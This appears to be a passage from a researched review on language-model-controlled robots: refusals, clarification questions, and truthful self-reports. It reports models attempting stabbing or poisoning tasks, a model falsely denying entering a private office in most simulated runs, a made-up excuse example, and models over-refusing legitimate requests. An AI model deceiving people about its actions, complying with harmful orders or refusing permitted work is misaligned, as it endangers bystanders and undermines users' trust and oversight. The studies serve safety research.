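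A team that gives a general model full control of a robot shouldn't count on it to refuse bad orders. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark that put Astra, Fable 5.1 and the specialised model MolmoAct2 in charge of real robot arms and gave them five hazardous tasks. In 300 trials there were 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided, each model attempted each task 20 times, so one model refused one task every time and the other 14 combinations of model and task produced two refusals in 280 trials. A bystander who sees an arm start such a task can tell from the movement that the robot will attempt it, and doesn't have to infer this from a question the robot asks.

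### What restriction costs

Restricting a model can make a robot much less capable. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports tests by the data company Toloka on a two-armed robot. When Astra controlled the arms directly, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from predefined motions described in text, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at the easier test. These results come from one company's tests on one robot, and HomeBody shows that a model can do useful work with a fixed set of skills if it also gets images and feedback. Direct control was also expensive, at about $5 per attempt.

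These figures concern movement, and a team can restrict speech separately. For example, the language model could choose every action for a robot like HomeBody, while the robot still reports the results using templates such as "I took the [object] from the [place]."

Restricted speech also has drawbacks. If a grandmother asks whether she can take her tablet with grapefruit juice, a template robot can only say that it doesn't know, and she might phone the pharmacist or guess. A freely conversing model would probably give her a useful answer. But its mistakes may be more convincing than a template's, since Jones and colleagues found that conversations persuaded more students than fixed messages did.

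Templates can mislead people too, as the question about the two Seans did. A robot that says "Task complete" after delivering the wrong bottle gives grandmother a reason to swallow its contents. If it says "I can't do that" both when a drawer is stuck and when an order is forbidden, people can't tell a mechanical problem from a refusal. Templates are easier to fix, though, because the team can find the misleading sentence in a list and rewrite it once. With a freely conversing model, the team can change the prompt but then has to test whether the change altered other replies.

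### Choosing an arrangement

It makes more sense to choose an arrangement for each topic than for the whole robot. A care robot could use templates for medicine and converse freely about the garden. For each topic, the answers to a few questions narrow the choice:

- How much harm would a false statement do, and would the listener find out in time? Medicine calls for templates, or for wording that software checks against a record.
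- Does another component know the facts? Wording only works if it does. Without such a record, there is nothing to compare the model's sentence with.
- Can the team list what the robot needs to say? It probably can for deliveries, but not for an evening's company.
- Could someone give a forbidden order or make an offensive remark? Other software should then settle whether to refuse before the model phrases anything, including a question.
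- If the model also acts, does each action leave a readable record, and can something outside the model stop it? If not, full control is hard to justify around people who could be hurt.

A robot that uses different arrangements for different topics has to recognise which topic it is on, and it will sometimes fail. If grandmother mentions her medicine five times a day and the software misses 2% of those remarks, the model meant for free conversation will answer one of them about every ten days. The team therefore has to test what that model says about medicine, even though it was only supposed to talk about the garden.

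## Checking what a reply implies before the robot says it

A robot should work out whether it would carry out an order before it says anything that suggests it would or wouldn't, whichever parts of the robot a language model controls. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, in which Jackson and Williams traced the "which one?" fault through DIARC, also presents an algorithm to fix it. The algorithm checks every possible meaning of an ambiguous order first, so that the robot asks only about meanings it would act on.

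### The algorithm, step by step

The algorithm starts when the robot finds more than one candidate for a phrase such as "the notebook".

1. It lists the possible readings of the order. "Destroy the notebook" has two if there is a red notebook and a green one.
2. For each reading, it makes a temporary copy of what the robot knows about itself and its surroundings, where it can try out actions without real consequences.
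3. In that copy, it looks for a series of actions that would fulfil the order without any forbidden action or forbidden state.
4. If it finds one, it adds the reading to a list of acceptable readings. If not, it adds the reading to a second list and records why it failed. The action may be forbidden, for example, or the robot may not know how to do it.
5. It counts the acceptable readings. If there are none, the robot explains why it can't act on each one. If there is one, the robot says that it assumes the person meant this, and starts. If there are several, it asks which of them the person meant and leaves out the rest.

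Jackson and Williams demonstrate this with a simulated robot that can see two notebooks, a plastic vase, a fragile vase and a mug. Under its rules, the robot may not destroy anything or fetch the fragile vase, perhaps because it might drop the vase.

| Order | Acceptable readings | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Get the notebook | Both notebooks | Asks whether the person wants the green one or the red one |
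| Destroy the notebook | None | Says that it can't destroy either one because destroying is forbidden |
| Get the vase | The plastic vase | Says that it assumes the plastic vase, explains why it can't get the fragile one, and starts |

The old software would have asked "which one?" all three times.

When only one reading is acceptable, the robot assumes the speaker meant that one and doesn't ask. Jackson and Williams chose this because asking every time would slow down people who meant the acceptable reading anyway. They acknowledge that some people, including children, give robots malicious orders, but the robot has already checked that the action it is about to take is acceptable. It could still be wrong about what the person wants, for instance if there is a third vase that it can't see.

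This choice is riskier when the robot's rules are incomplete. Suppose the grandson says "Bring grandmother her pills" when she has already had her blood pressure tablet. The rules forbid a second tablet on the same day, but nobody wrote a rule against sleeping pills in the morning. Only one acceptable reading remains, so the robot announces that it assumes he means the sleeping pills and fetches them. The old software would have asked which bottle he wanted, and he might have noticed the problem. Jackson and Williams suggest that the robot ask for confirmation wherever a wrong assumption could have very serious consequences, which clearly includes fetching medicine.

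### The cash-box experiment

To test the new replies, Jackson and Williams showed 80 Americans on Mechanical Turk one of two videos. They used videos because they thought it unethical to have participants give an order that the participants believed was wrong. In both videos, a person arrives at an office, learns from Pepper that nobody else is in yet, decides they deserve a bonus for working alone, and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. In one video, Pepper asks whether to steal the green cash box or the red one. In the other, it says that it can't steal either because stealing is forbidden. DIARC generated both replies, the first with the old software and the second with the new algorithm.

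| Prediction for people who heard the refusal | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| They find the robot more intelligent | 797.6 |
| They find its reply more appropriate | 7,691.4 |
| They think the robot considers the theft less permissible | 12,924.4 |
| They themselves consider it less permissible for the robot to obey | 18.7 |

The evidence is much weaker for participants' own moral judgement than for the other measures. The tests were also one-tailed, meaning they covered only differences in the predicted direction. This roughly doubles a Bayes factor when the result is in that direction, so a two-tailed test would have given a Bayes factor of about 9 for participants' own judgement.

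Unlike in the earlier experiments, both groups heard the same request, so the request can't explain the difference between them. But no group heard the request without a reply. Suppose such a group would have rated the theft 20 out of 100 for permissibility. If the question group averaged 30 and the refusal group 20, the question weakened the norm. If they averaged 20 and 10, the refusal strengthened it. The 10-point difference between the groups would be the same in both cases. Jackson and Williams therefore conclude that their method "reinforced the norm of not stealing, or at least avoided weakening" it.

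Pepper also said twice in its refusal that stealing is forbidden, while the question included no rule. Some participants may have reported the rule they had just heard. A video in which Pepper only says "No" would help separate the effect of refusing from the effect of citing a rule.

For theft, a designer should prefer the refusal either way. The difference matters more for rules that people disagree about, because a robot's refusal can change people's minds when it strengthens a norm.

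### Two checks for a language model

A robot that uses a language model needs the same check on candidate actions, plus a second check on the sentence it generates. The second check is needed because a language model can add implications, whereas DIARC's templates mention only the readings that the algorithm gives them.

Suppose the care-home visitor asks the robot for the sleeping resident's purse. There are two purses, one brown and one black, and the software correctly tells the model to refuse. The model might write, "Sorry, I can't take the brown purse while she's asleep." A listener could conclude from this that the robot would take the black purse, or the brown one once she wakes up.

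To catch this, the team could give a second model the order, the setting and the draft, and ask it which actions a listener would now expect the robot to perform. Ordinary software would compare that list with the results of the first check. If the list contained a forbidden action, the robot would discard the draft and use a fixed refusal. The team shouldn't give the second model the results of the first check, because the listener doesn't know them.

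Williams and colleagues similarly suggest in *Voice in the Machine*, their column for Communications of the ACM, that before making a statement, a robot might reason about what people could infer from it and whether those inferences would reveal private information. A reply such as "She can't come to the phone, she's with the oncologist" would pass a check for forbidden actions but fail this one.

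There is little direct evidence on how well language models would do either check. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compares models' interpretations of implied meanings with people's, but it covers what users imply when they want information or guidance, or express a feeling. A checker has to work out what a sentence implies about the robot's willingness to act. A team would therefore have to build its own test set, with human listeners providing the correct answers.

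Models have a clearer weakness when they judge permissibility. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) analyses 972,000 responses from nine models to prompts that included a nudge towards a right or a wrong answer. On factual questions, the models followed helpful nudges more than harmful ones. They scored 1.58 on a measure where 1 means no difference. On moral questions they scored 1.04, and more capable models did no better. Asking the models to reason step by step made them follow both kinds of nudge more often.

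The person in the cash-box video gave this kind of nudge by claiming to deserve a bonus. A permissibility checker should therefore receive the proposed action and the relevant facts, but not the speaker's arguments for the action. But an argument can contain a relevant fact. If the visitor says "She asked me to fetch it", the robot needs a way to verify the claim, such as waking the resident or calling a nurse.

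These checks take time, and a neutral sound or a light would fill the pause more safely than "Okay" or "One moment".

### Robots that ask for help when they are unsure

Many newer robots decide whether to ask a question by measuring how uncertain their language model is. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a version called KnowNo. A language model reads the order and a description of the scene, then writes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five by letter, and KnowNo treats the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. It keeps the options above a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help.

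The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The team first collects, say, 400 example situations with known correct answers and gives each a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct answer. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st smallest score, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. As long as new situations resemble the examples, the correct option will be among those it keeps at least 85% of the time. (KnowNo uses a slightly stricter version so that it can reuse the same examples.)

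Ren and colleagues' opening example is the order "Place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model's confidence is 0.6 for the plastic bowl and 0.3 for the metal one, both clear the threshold and the robot asks which bowl to use. The paper presents this as the right response, since guessing wrong could damage the microwave or start a fire. But the question gives anyone who doesn't know about metal in microwaves a reason to think either bowl is safe. If Jackson and Williams's algorithm included a rule against heating metal, the robot would assume the person meant the plastic bowl and explain why.

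KnowNo has no separate filter for permissibility. Its kitchen tests include unsafe orders as one of seven types, but a single confidence figure has to reflect both what the person probably means and whether it is safe. The guarantee also assumes that the person chooses correctly, which *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) identifies as a limitation. It therefore doesn't hold if the robot asks for help and the person wrongly replies "the metal one".

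In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) measured how often unsafe options reach this stage by testing several methods with GPT-4 on kitchen tasks that emphasised safety. Before the model chooses, their own method gives it similar past tasks with written explanations of which options were valid.

| Method | Unsafe option among those kept | Robot certain about an unsafe action | Unnecessary questions on clear orders |
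|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 7.0% | 1.0% | 51.3% |
| Introspective planning with conformal prediction | 3.0% | 1.5% | 6.4% |
| Introspective planning without it | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

With KnowNo, the robot acts unsafely in 1% of cases. In roughly another 6%, it could offer the person something unsafe, because when it keeps several options it turns them into a question. A team that counted only unsafe actions would miss these offers. Introspective planning reduces them without an explicit filter, though the version that does best lacks the statistical guarantee.

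Some later systems leave even less room for refusal. The robot's prompt in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* has the model score each possible behaviour by how well it fits the instruction, but doesn't allow all the scores to be zero, so the scores can't show that none of the behaviours is acceptable.

*CATWAY* treats unsafe instructions as a separate category. In text tests, it was given 142 unsafe instructions with each of six configurations of small language models. Across the 852 decisions, it refused 849 times, asked three times and never carried out an unsafe instruction. Its penalties favour asking across a wide range of probabilities, but in these tests it was rarely unsure enough for that to matter. Each instruction counted as either ambiguous or unsafe, so the results don't show separately how it handles one that is both, such as "Destroy the notebook".

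The tests show another reason for a robot not to ask about forbidden orders. When the robot asked a question, a scripted person insisted, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." A cheaper version of *CATWAY* then carried out one unsafe instruction. A needless question can therefore lead the robot to carry out a forbidden order, as well as make it seem willing to.

Newer models may ask fewer questions. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models followed instructions for placing pieces. GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns with images and 23.8% of turns with text descriptions, while GPT-5.5 asked in 6.2% and 8.8%. But almost all the questions named the piece that the model might confuse with another, much as the question about the two Seans named both men.

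A team that uses KnowNo or a similar method can add Jackson and Williams's check after the robot lists its options and before it asks its question. If the check removes only forbidden options, the success guarantee still holds for people who want something permissible. If no options remain, the robot should refuse.

### Wording a refusal

People may dislike a robot that refuses clumsily. A refusal threatens what linguists call positive face, a person's wish for others to approve of her desires and character. Jackson and Williams report that *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), their earlier study with Ruchen Wen, found that robots became less likeable when the politeness of their refusals didn't match the severity of the wrong. Jackson and Williams's algorithm doesn't adjust politeness to severity, so it would use the same flat sentence about a "forbidden action" for a stolen cash box and a borrowed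 pen.

The robot could refuse a mild request, such as telling a colleague that someone left at five when she left at half past four, by saying "I'd rather not tell him that." That wording would be much too weak a response to an order to punch Sean, and "No, I won't hit anyone" would be better.

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) compares styles of refusal. Participants read short stories, such as one in which a supervisor orders a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity, and judged possible responses. They rated constructive refusals, which offer a safe alternative such as fetching a dolly, as the safest and most trustworthy, and refusals that expressed worry as the most empathetic. Kuzmenko and Shvai then used the ratings to build a simulation for training robots, so the simulation's results on trust over time depend on how well reactions to stories predict reactions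 to a real robot.

When a robot refuses a request, the alternative it offers can have implications too. "I can't take her purse, but I can bring you her coat" offers the visitor something else that doesn't belong to him. The robot should therefore check the alternative as if someone had commanded it to do it.

The order in which a robot runs its tests can also affect its explanation. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell et al., 2026) describes a sequence that Briggs and Scheutz proposed for deciding whether to accept a command. The robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do so now, whether its social role obliges it to, and finally whether the task is morally permissible. If it reports only the first test it fails, it will tell the visitor that it can't reach the purse. The robot should run the moral test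 even after another has failed, and give the moral reason first.

### When a weak reply seems like approval

None of this helps when a man tells a sexist joke beside the robot, because he hasn't ordered it to do anything. An algorithm triggered by an ambiguous order won't run, and the robot may carry on talking about the meeting room. Williams and colleagues worry that people will take such a reply as tacit approval, but they also think a careful response could show the team that the remark was a serious matter.

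Language models don't reliably provide that response. *EMBRACE* (2025) examines how they reply to toxic opinions in text. Human experts disagreed with these opinions fairly consistently, whether users stated or only implied them. The models' replies were less consistent, and were often neutral or even in agreement. *EMBRACE* concludes that neutral replies may not be enough of a safeguard, especially when the prejudice is indirect. These findings support the worry about what a robot might say, but they don't show how bystanders would interpret its reply.

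*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies language models' refusals, and its labels can help a team define a weak reply more precisely. A reply takes a "negative stance" only if it explicitly presents the person's request or intention as wrong. Naming the type of content isn't enough, so answering the joke with "That was a joke about women" takes no negative stance. "That joke wasn't fair to Maria" does take one.

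The earlier sentence check can cover replies to remarks that may be offensive if the team also asks whether a listener would think the remark was acceptable after hearing the reply. The team should ask the same about silence, which is also an option. The robot may have misheard, or missed that two friends were quoting a film. If it is mistaken, a brief objection such as "I don't find that funny" does less harm than a public accusation of sexism.

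### Where the checks fail

An order can have too many possible meanings for the robot to check them all. "Take the thing to the place" has 200 if there are 20 objects and 10 rooms. Jackson and Williams suggest that the robot check and mention only the two or three most likely meanings, or say which phrases it didn't understand. The second approach doesn't name any forbidden option, but it can still imply that the robot is willing to obey. If someone says "Smash the thing" and the robot replies "Which thing?", it seems ready to smash something. The robot should first check whether its rules forbid the action for every object, and refuse immediately if they do.

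They also concede that it is less reasonable for the robot to assume a person meant the only acceptable reading when there are dozens of possible readings. If a person tells the robot to shred "the letter" and the robot is allowed to shred only one particular letter of the 30 on the desk, the person probably meant a different one.

The algorithm also depends on someone having written the right rules. DIARC uses lists of forbidden actions and states, but what is permissible varies with the robot's role. In Jackson and Williams's example, a robot working as a waiter may bring a guest a glass of wine, but one working as a babysitter should refuse to bring wine to a child.

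Stricter checks make robots refuse or question more harmless orders. Kuzmenko and Shvai found that training methods designed for safety also made simulated robots more likely to be overly cautious. On household tasks, *CATWAY* carried out 72% of clear, permitted instructions, compared with 92% for a model that simply chose whether to execute, ask or refuse. Staff in a busy kitchen might respond by switching the checks off.

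Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, collected responses from 18 configurations of language models to requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, even when helping posed no separate safety risk. A care robot with the same habit might refuse to bring a resident her own phone because the home has a rule that staff keep phones overnight. Saying "That isn't allowed" would also imply to everyone listening that the robot sides with the home.

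Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a user should be able to override a robot's refusal when the only danger is to herself or when the objection is ethical, social or even legal, provided that she understands what she is doing and accepts liability. She shouldn't be able to override a refusal that protects others nearby. Allowing overrides respects the choice of a resident who wants a glass of wine against advice. But explaining the override aloud can bring back the original problem, because "I can't steal the cash box unless you accept responsibility" implies that the robot would steal it for someone who did. For orders like this one, the robot should have no override, or at least not mention one.

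### When the robot moralises

A robot that avoids implying the wrong thing may start lecturing people instead. Suppose the resident asks for wine and the robot replies, "It's irresponsible to drink at your age. Tea would be a better choice." Under the definitions in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the first sentence takes a negative stance. The second is a "normative suggestion" because it presents an alternative as more appropriate than what she asked for. If the robot said only "Your care plan says no alcohol, but I can call the nurse", it would refuse without judging her. A team can check its transcripts for negative stances and normative suggestions and decide which refusals need them.

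A robot that gives its moral opinion is giving advice, and people may hold it responsible. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) recruited 555 people to read about a runaway train in a coal mine. The train will kill four miners unless a repairman diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. He asks his assistant for an opinion and, depending on the version, a human or a robot advises him either to divert the train or not to.

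| Average rating | Human adviser | Robot adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for advising him to divert the train (0 to 10) | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Blame for advising him not to (0 to 10) | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Moral trust, both kinds of advice (0 to 7) | 4.5 | 3.7 |

People blamed the robot more than the human overall (Bayes factor 122.4). They also trusted it less morally, although they had about as much confidence in its reliability and competence as in the human's. Williams and colleagues predicted in their column that people would extend ethical trust to talking robots. This result suggests they extend less of it to a robot than to a person, at least when they read about the robot.

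Starr and colleagues excluded the 38.9% of participants in the robot groups who rejected the idea of blaming a robot, so the ratings come only from people willing to treat it as responsible. The experiment also measured opinions of the adviser, not whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

Both kinds of adviser earned more trust when they recommended diverting the train. A company that adjusted its robot's moral advice to maximise trust would therefore make the robot more likely to recommend sacrificing one person for several, whether or not that is right. Starr and colleagues warn against choosing advice by popularity alone. They cite research suggesting that people may like certain rebukes from robots partly because the wording fits harmful gender stereotypes. If a team tests its robot's refusals only by asking users which they prefer, it could unknowingly choose wording that fits the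 same stereotypes.

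## Keeping the robot's statements about itself and its actions true

A robot can refuse every forbidden order and still mislead people about what it has done, what it can see and what it can do. Suppose a care assistant is about to push a bed through a fire door and asks the robot on the other side whether the way is clear. She can't see past the door to check the answer, so if the robot wrongly says yes, she could push the bed into somebody.

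A visitor can check what a robot tells her about a pharmacy's closing time by reading the sign on the door, but when she asks the robot about itself, the only evidence is usually inside the machine. She may ask why it stopped, whether it recorded her conversation or whether it noticed her standing behind it. She will seldom find out if the answer was wrong, so she gets no reason to doubt the next one.

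A robot's body also leads people to assume things about its abilities before it speaks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* that a robot's appearance makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is. A robot with two large eyes seems to see whatever it faces, even if its only working camera is in its chest. Someone who believes the eyes work may step in front of the robot and expect it to stop.

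### The robot that denied entering the office

The Claude models that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested were nearly always honest in written hypotheticals, but Fable 5.1 often gave a false account of its actions when it controlled a simulated robot. In 62 of 100 runs, it denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

"Knew or suspected" covers two different faults. In the first, the model denies that the robot went in even though its own evidence shows that it did. In the second, the evidence only suggests that the robot went in, and the model flatly denies it when it could truthfully say "I may have gone in". Both denials give the person who asked the same false assurance.

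*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found a similar gap in refusals, which fell from 73–84% in text to 18–25% when models controlled a robot. The gap in honesty arises partly because a written hypothetical can state where the robot has been, whereas a model controlling a robot has to work this out. That could lead to many honest mistakes, but it doesn't explain the 62 denials, because in those runs the model at least suspected the truth.

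With 100 runs, the rate of false denials is probably between about 52% and 71% in this one simulated scenario, which the researchers designed to bring out failures. To estimate the rate for a real robot, a team would also need to know how often the robot is somewhere it shouldn't be and is then asked about it, which nobody has measured. If that happened once in 500 errands and the model behaved as it did in the simulation, the robot would give a false denial about once in 800 errands.

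A robot can also give a false account of its actions without denying anything. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes a mismatch in which a robot generates a sensible plan and then acts against it, or does the right thing for the wrong internal reasons. Suppose a robot plans to take the corridor but cuts through the office. If its software writes the spoken report from the plan, the robot will say it took the corridor. The software has to write the report from a record of what the motors and sensors did.

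### Do explanations help people notice errors?

People often ask a robot to explain itself because they hope the explanation will show whether it made a mistake. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this hope in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using a language model but no robot. They gave each participant, all of whom had finished high school, eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with the model's answers, four of which were correct. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

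The researchers chose problems that participants mostly couldn't solve, so that they would have to rely on the explanation. Somebody asking a robot what happened in another room is in much the same position. There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- the reasoning trace, which is the text the model produced on its way to the answer
- a summary of that trace
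- a one-sided explanation, written afterwards, of why the answer was right
- a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements overall | Responses rating the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
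| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though of wrong ones by less than 4 percentage points. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Two-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but so did summaries, by smaller margins.

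The percentages for right and wrong answers each come from about 100 judgements, so chance alone could easily produce the 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers seen with two-sided explanations. The idea is promising but unproven.

The results on helpfulness are more worrying for anyone who chooses explanations based on what users say they like. People rated one-sided explanations the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. But a different model wrote those explanations without solving the problems itself, so they couldn't have described how the first model reached its answers. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong. People who found the trace unhelpful accepted 36% and made better judgements overall.

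Explanations can still help people judge answers, so none of this means that a robot should keep quiet. On problems that participants said they couldn't solve, they judged 47% of answers correctly with no explanation, 51% with a one-sided explanation, and between 57% and 59% with a trace, a summary or a two-sided explanation. But the participants could reread everything on a screen, which someone listening to a robot can't do.

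### One log and three explanations

Imagine that a care-home robot takes a jug of water to room 12 and arrives late. Its log looks like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Task: take jug to room 12 |
| 14:03:41 | Object 0.4 m ahead; camera's best label "person", score 0.38; stop |
| 14:03:56 | Object still there; new route through day room |
| 14:05:20 | Contact on left side; no camera covers this side; stop |
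| 14:05:26 | No contact; continue |
| 14:06:02 | Gripper opens at map position of room 12 |

A nurse asks, "What took you so long?" The robot might give her any of these explanations.

| Kind of explanation | What the robot says |
|---|---|
| Faithful | "Something blocked the corridor, so I went through the day room. Something touched my left side there, and I stopped for six seconds." |
| Plausible but false | "Mrs Patel was in the corridor. I waited for her, then went the long way round so I wouldn't disturb her." |
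| Suitably uncertain | "Something blocked the corridor, possibly a person, so I went through the day room. My left side touched something there that I couldn't see. Please check that nobody's hurt." |

The nurse may well like the false explanation best because it is short and makes the robot sound considerate. A program could reject it by searching the log for Mrs Patel, since the log names nobody. The made-up motive is harder to detect because the robot did take a longer route. It did so only because an object was in the way, and no log entry concerns disturbing anyone.

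The false explanation also leaves out the contact in the day room, and a program that compares each sentence with the log won't detect an omission. The team therefore needs a list of events that the robot must always mention, such as contact with something unidentified, a dropped object, an emergency stop or entry into a private room. The robot can use a template to report these events even if a language model words everything else.

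The faithful explanation contains nothing false, but "something touched my left side" could make the nurse think of a chair when it may have been a resident's foot. In the uncertain explanation, the robot makes clear that it doesn't know what it touched, which gives her a reason to go and look.

Logs can mislead as well. If the last entry read "Jug delivered", the robot would report a delivery even if its map was wrong and the jug was in room 14. An entry that records only the measurement, here the location where the gripper opened, makes it easier to find out later what went wrong.

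### Building explanations from records

*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) presents one way to ground explanations, or tie them to recorded data or verified knowledge. The method uses an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, from which software can draw conclusions.

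In their test, a robot arm and a person inspected a tray of 12 metal computer-drive cases, and did the task 18 times. For each run, the software recorded the number of inspections, the total time and the number of times the robot was unsure. For each of these measures, it defined the typical range as the narrowest one that contained at least 68% of the runs, which meant 13 of the 18. A run counted as typical only if all three of its values fell within these ranges.

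The ontology compared the 18 runs in pairs, for a total of 153 comparisons, and older software turned each comparison into text. This text followed from the data but was nearly unreadable ("is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than"). A language model with 20 billion parameters then rewrote it, with instructions to shorten and simplify it while keeping the meaning. At the most detailed level, the average length fell from 1,789 words to 132, and the score on a standard readability scale, where higher means easier, rose from 48 to 85.

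Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues checked whether the rewritten text kept the original's meaning by comparing how often each word appeared in the two texts. At the most detailed level, the similarity was 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. This check can miss serious errors. In their example, one run takes 28.20 units of time and another takes 40.35. If the language model swapped the two figures, the rewritten text would contain the same words and get the same score, but the robot would describe the slower run as the faster one. A program could instead extract each figure from the rewritten text, together with the run it describes, and compare the pair with the record.

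Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues describe other systems that start from different records. Some fill in templates from a behaviour tree, which is a model of a robot's plan as goals, subgoals and actions. Others find relevant log entries and pass them to a language model. Templates won't add a Mrs Patel who isn't in the records, but they only answer questions the designer expected. A language model can answer a nurse's follow-up question, but each new answer needs checking against the log.

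### Saying no more than the sensors can support

A robot can have accurate data and still claim more than the data support. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged guide robot for blind people. Its camera software detected objects such as chairs and people, and a language model (Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5) turned the detections into short spoken comments. The prompt included an instruction to say so if the path was clear. But the camera software didn't detect walls or support beams, and some participants bumped into them. When the robot said "Clear path ahead", it had grounds to say only that it had detected no objects such as chairs or people.

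The prompt also limited comments to eight words, but two of the three examples in the paper have nine words, and one of those ends with "Continue forward safely." A designer who needs a strict limit on length or on words like "safely" has to enforce it with ordinary software.

Twelve people tried the robot. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. They walked with three versions of it:

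| Version | Information given to the model | Comment every | Satisfaction with explanations (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obstacles | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| 2 | Obstacles and planned route | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| 3 | Obstacles over a longer period and planned route | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

Version 2 also got higher trust ratings than version 3 (3.81 versus 3.49), but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Both versions with route data sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. So people were most satisfied with a robot that gave some false directions, though at least one participant noticed a mismatch and liked the comments less because of it.

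Satisfaction and trust were very strongly correlated (0.95), but both were measured by questionnaires that people filled in after the same walk, so the correlation doesn't show that the robot had earned the trust. Both participants with impaired vision said they trusted the robot because its comments were so definite, and one remarked that "it wasn't guessing."

Their reaction shows why a team can't simply make a robot hedge everything. A blind person at a corner needs a clear "turn left", and Wu and colleagues found that a hedged tone makes an AI system less persuasive even when it is right. It seems better to express uncertainty only about what the robot doesn't know, as in "Turn left. I can't tell if the door's open."

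To choose the wording, the team has to know how often the robot's detections are right at a given confidence score, since a score of 0.9 for "person" doesn't mean that a person is there 90% of the time. The team can find out by checking the images from, say, 200 past detections with scores around 0.9. If 188 of them show a person, the label is right 94% of the time. That might be accurate enough for the robot to say "There's someone in the corridor" as small talk, but it might not be for somebody about to push a bed through a door, for whom a missed person matters much more than a false detection.

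Some explanations contain claims about the listener. Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026), in *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*, give the example "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable." A robot that says this may have measured only that the listener looked away. Doğan and colleagues worry that a language model trained mostly on typical behaviour will misread, for instance, an autistic person's gaze or tone of voice, and then present the misreading as consideration.

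| Overclaim | What the robot would need to justify it | More defensible statement |
|---|---|---|
| "The path is clear." | Sensors that detect everything people could hit | "I don't see any chairs or people ahead." |
| "You seemed uncomfortable." | A reliable way to recognise discomfort in this person | "I moved back because you looked away." |
| "I can carry that." | The object's weight | "I can carry up to two kilos. Is it lighter than that?" |
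| "I didn't go into the office." | A complete record of its route | "My log doesn't show a visit, but three minutes are missing." |
| "I'm not recording you." | The current microphone and storage settings | A report of those settings, which software reads out directly |

The defensible statements are often longer, and long explanations cause other problems. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues warn in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) that a language model's explanations can be wordy enough to disrupt an interaction, especially in a group. In the guide-robot study, sighted people found a comment every two seconds excessive. The two participants with impaired vision didn't report being overloaded, and may have needed the extra information.

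A robot can handle this by giving a short answer first and more detail on request. The short answer must include the safety information, since many people won't ask for more. When Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues had a user ask for a shorter version of the most detailed explanations, the average length fell from 121 words to 61, and the word overlap with the original fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Cutting a text in half always loses some information, and in the water-jug example the robot could leave out the contact in the day room.

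### Correcting a mistake aloud

Ayaz and colleagues found that errors make people warier of a humanoid, which may tempt a team to leave a robot's mistakes uncorrected. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, offer some reassurance about admitting them, although they tested a text chatbot. They recruited 120 people to chat with "Drew", which made small talk and then said something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants got a correction from a web page, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or Drew itself.

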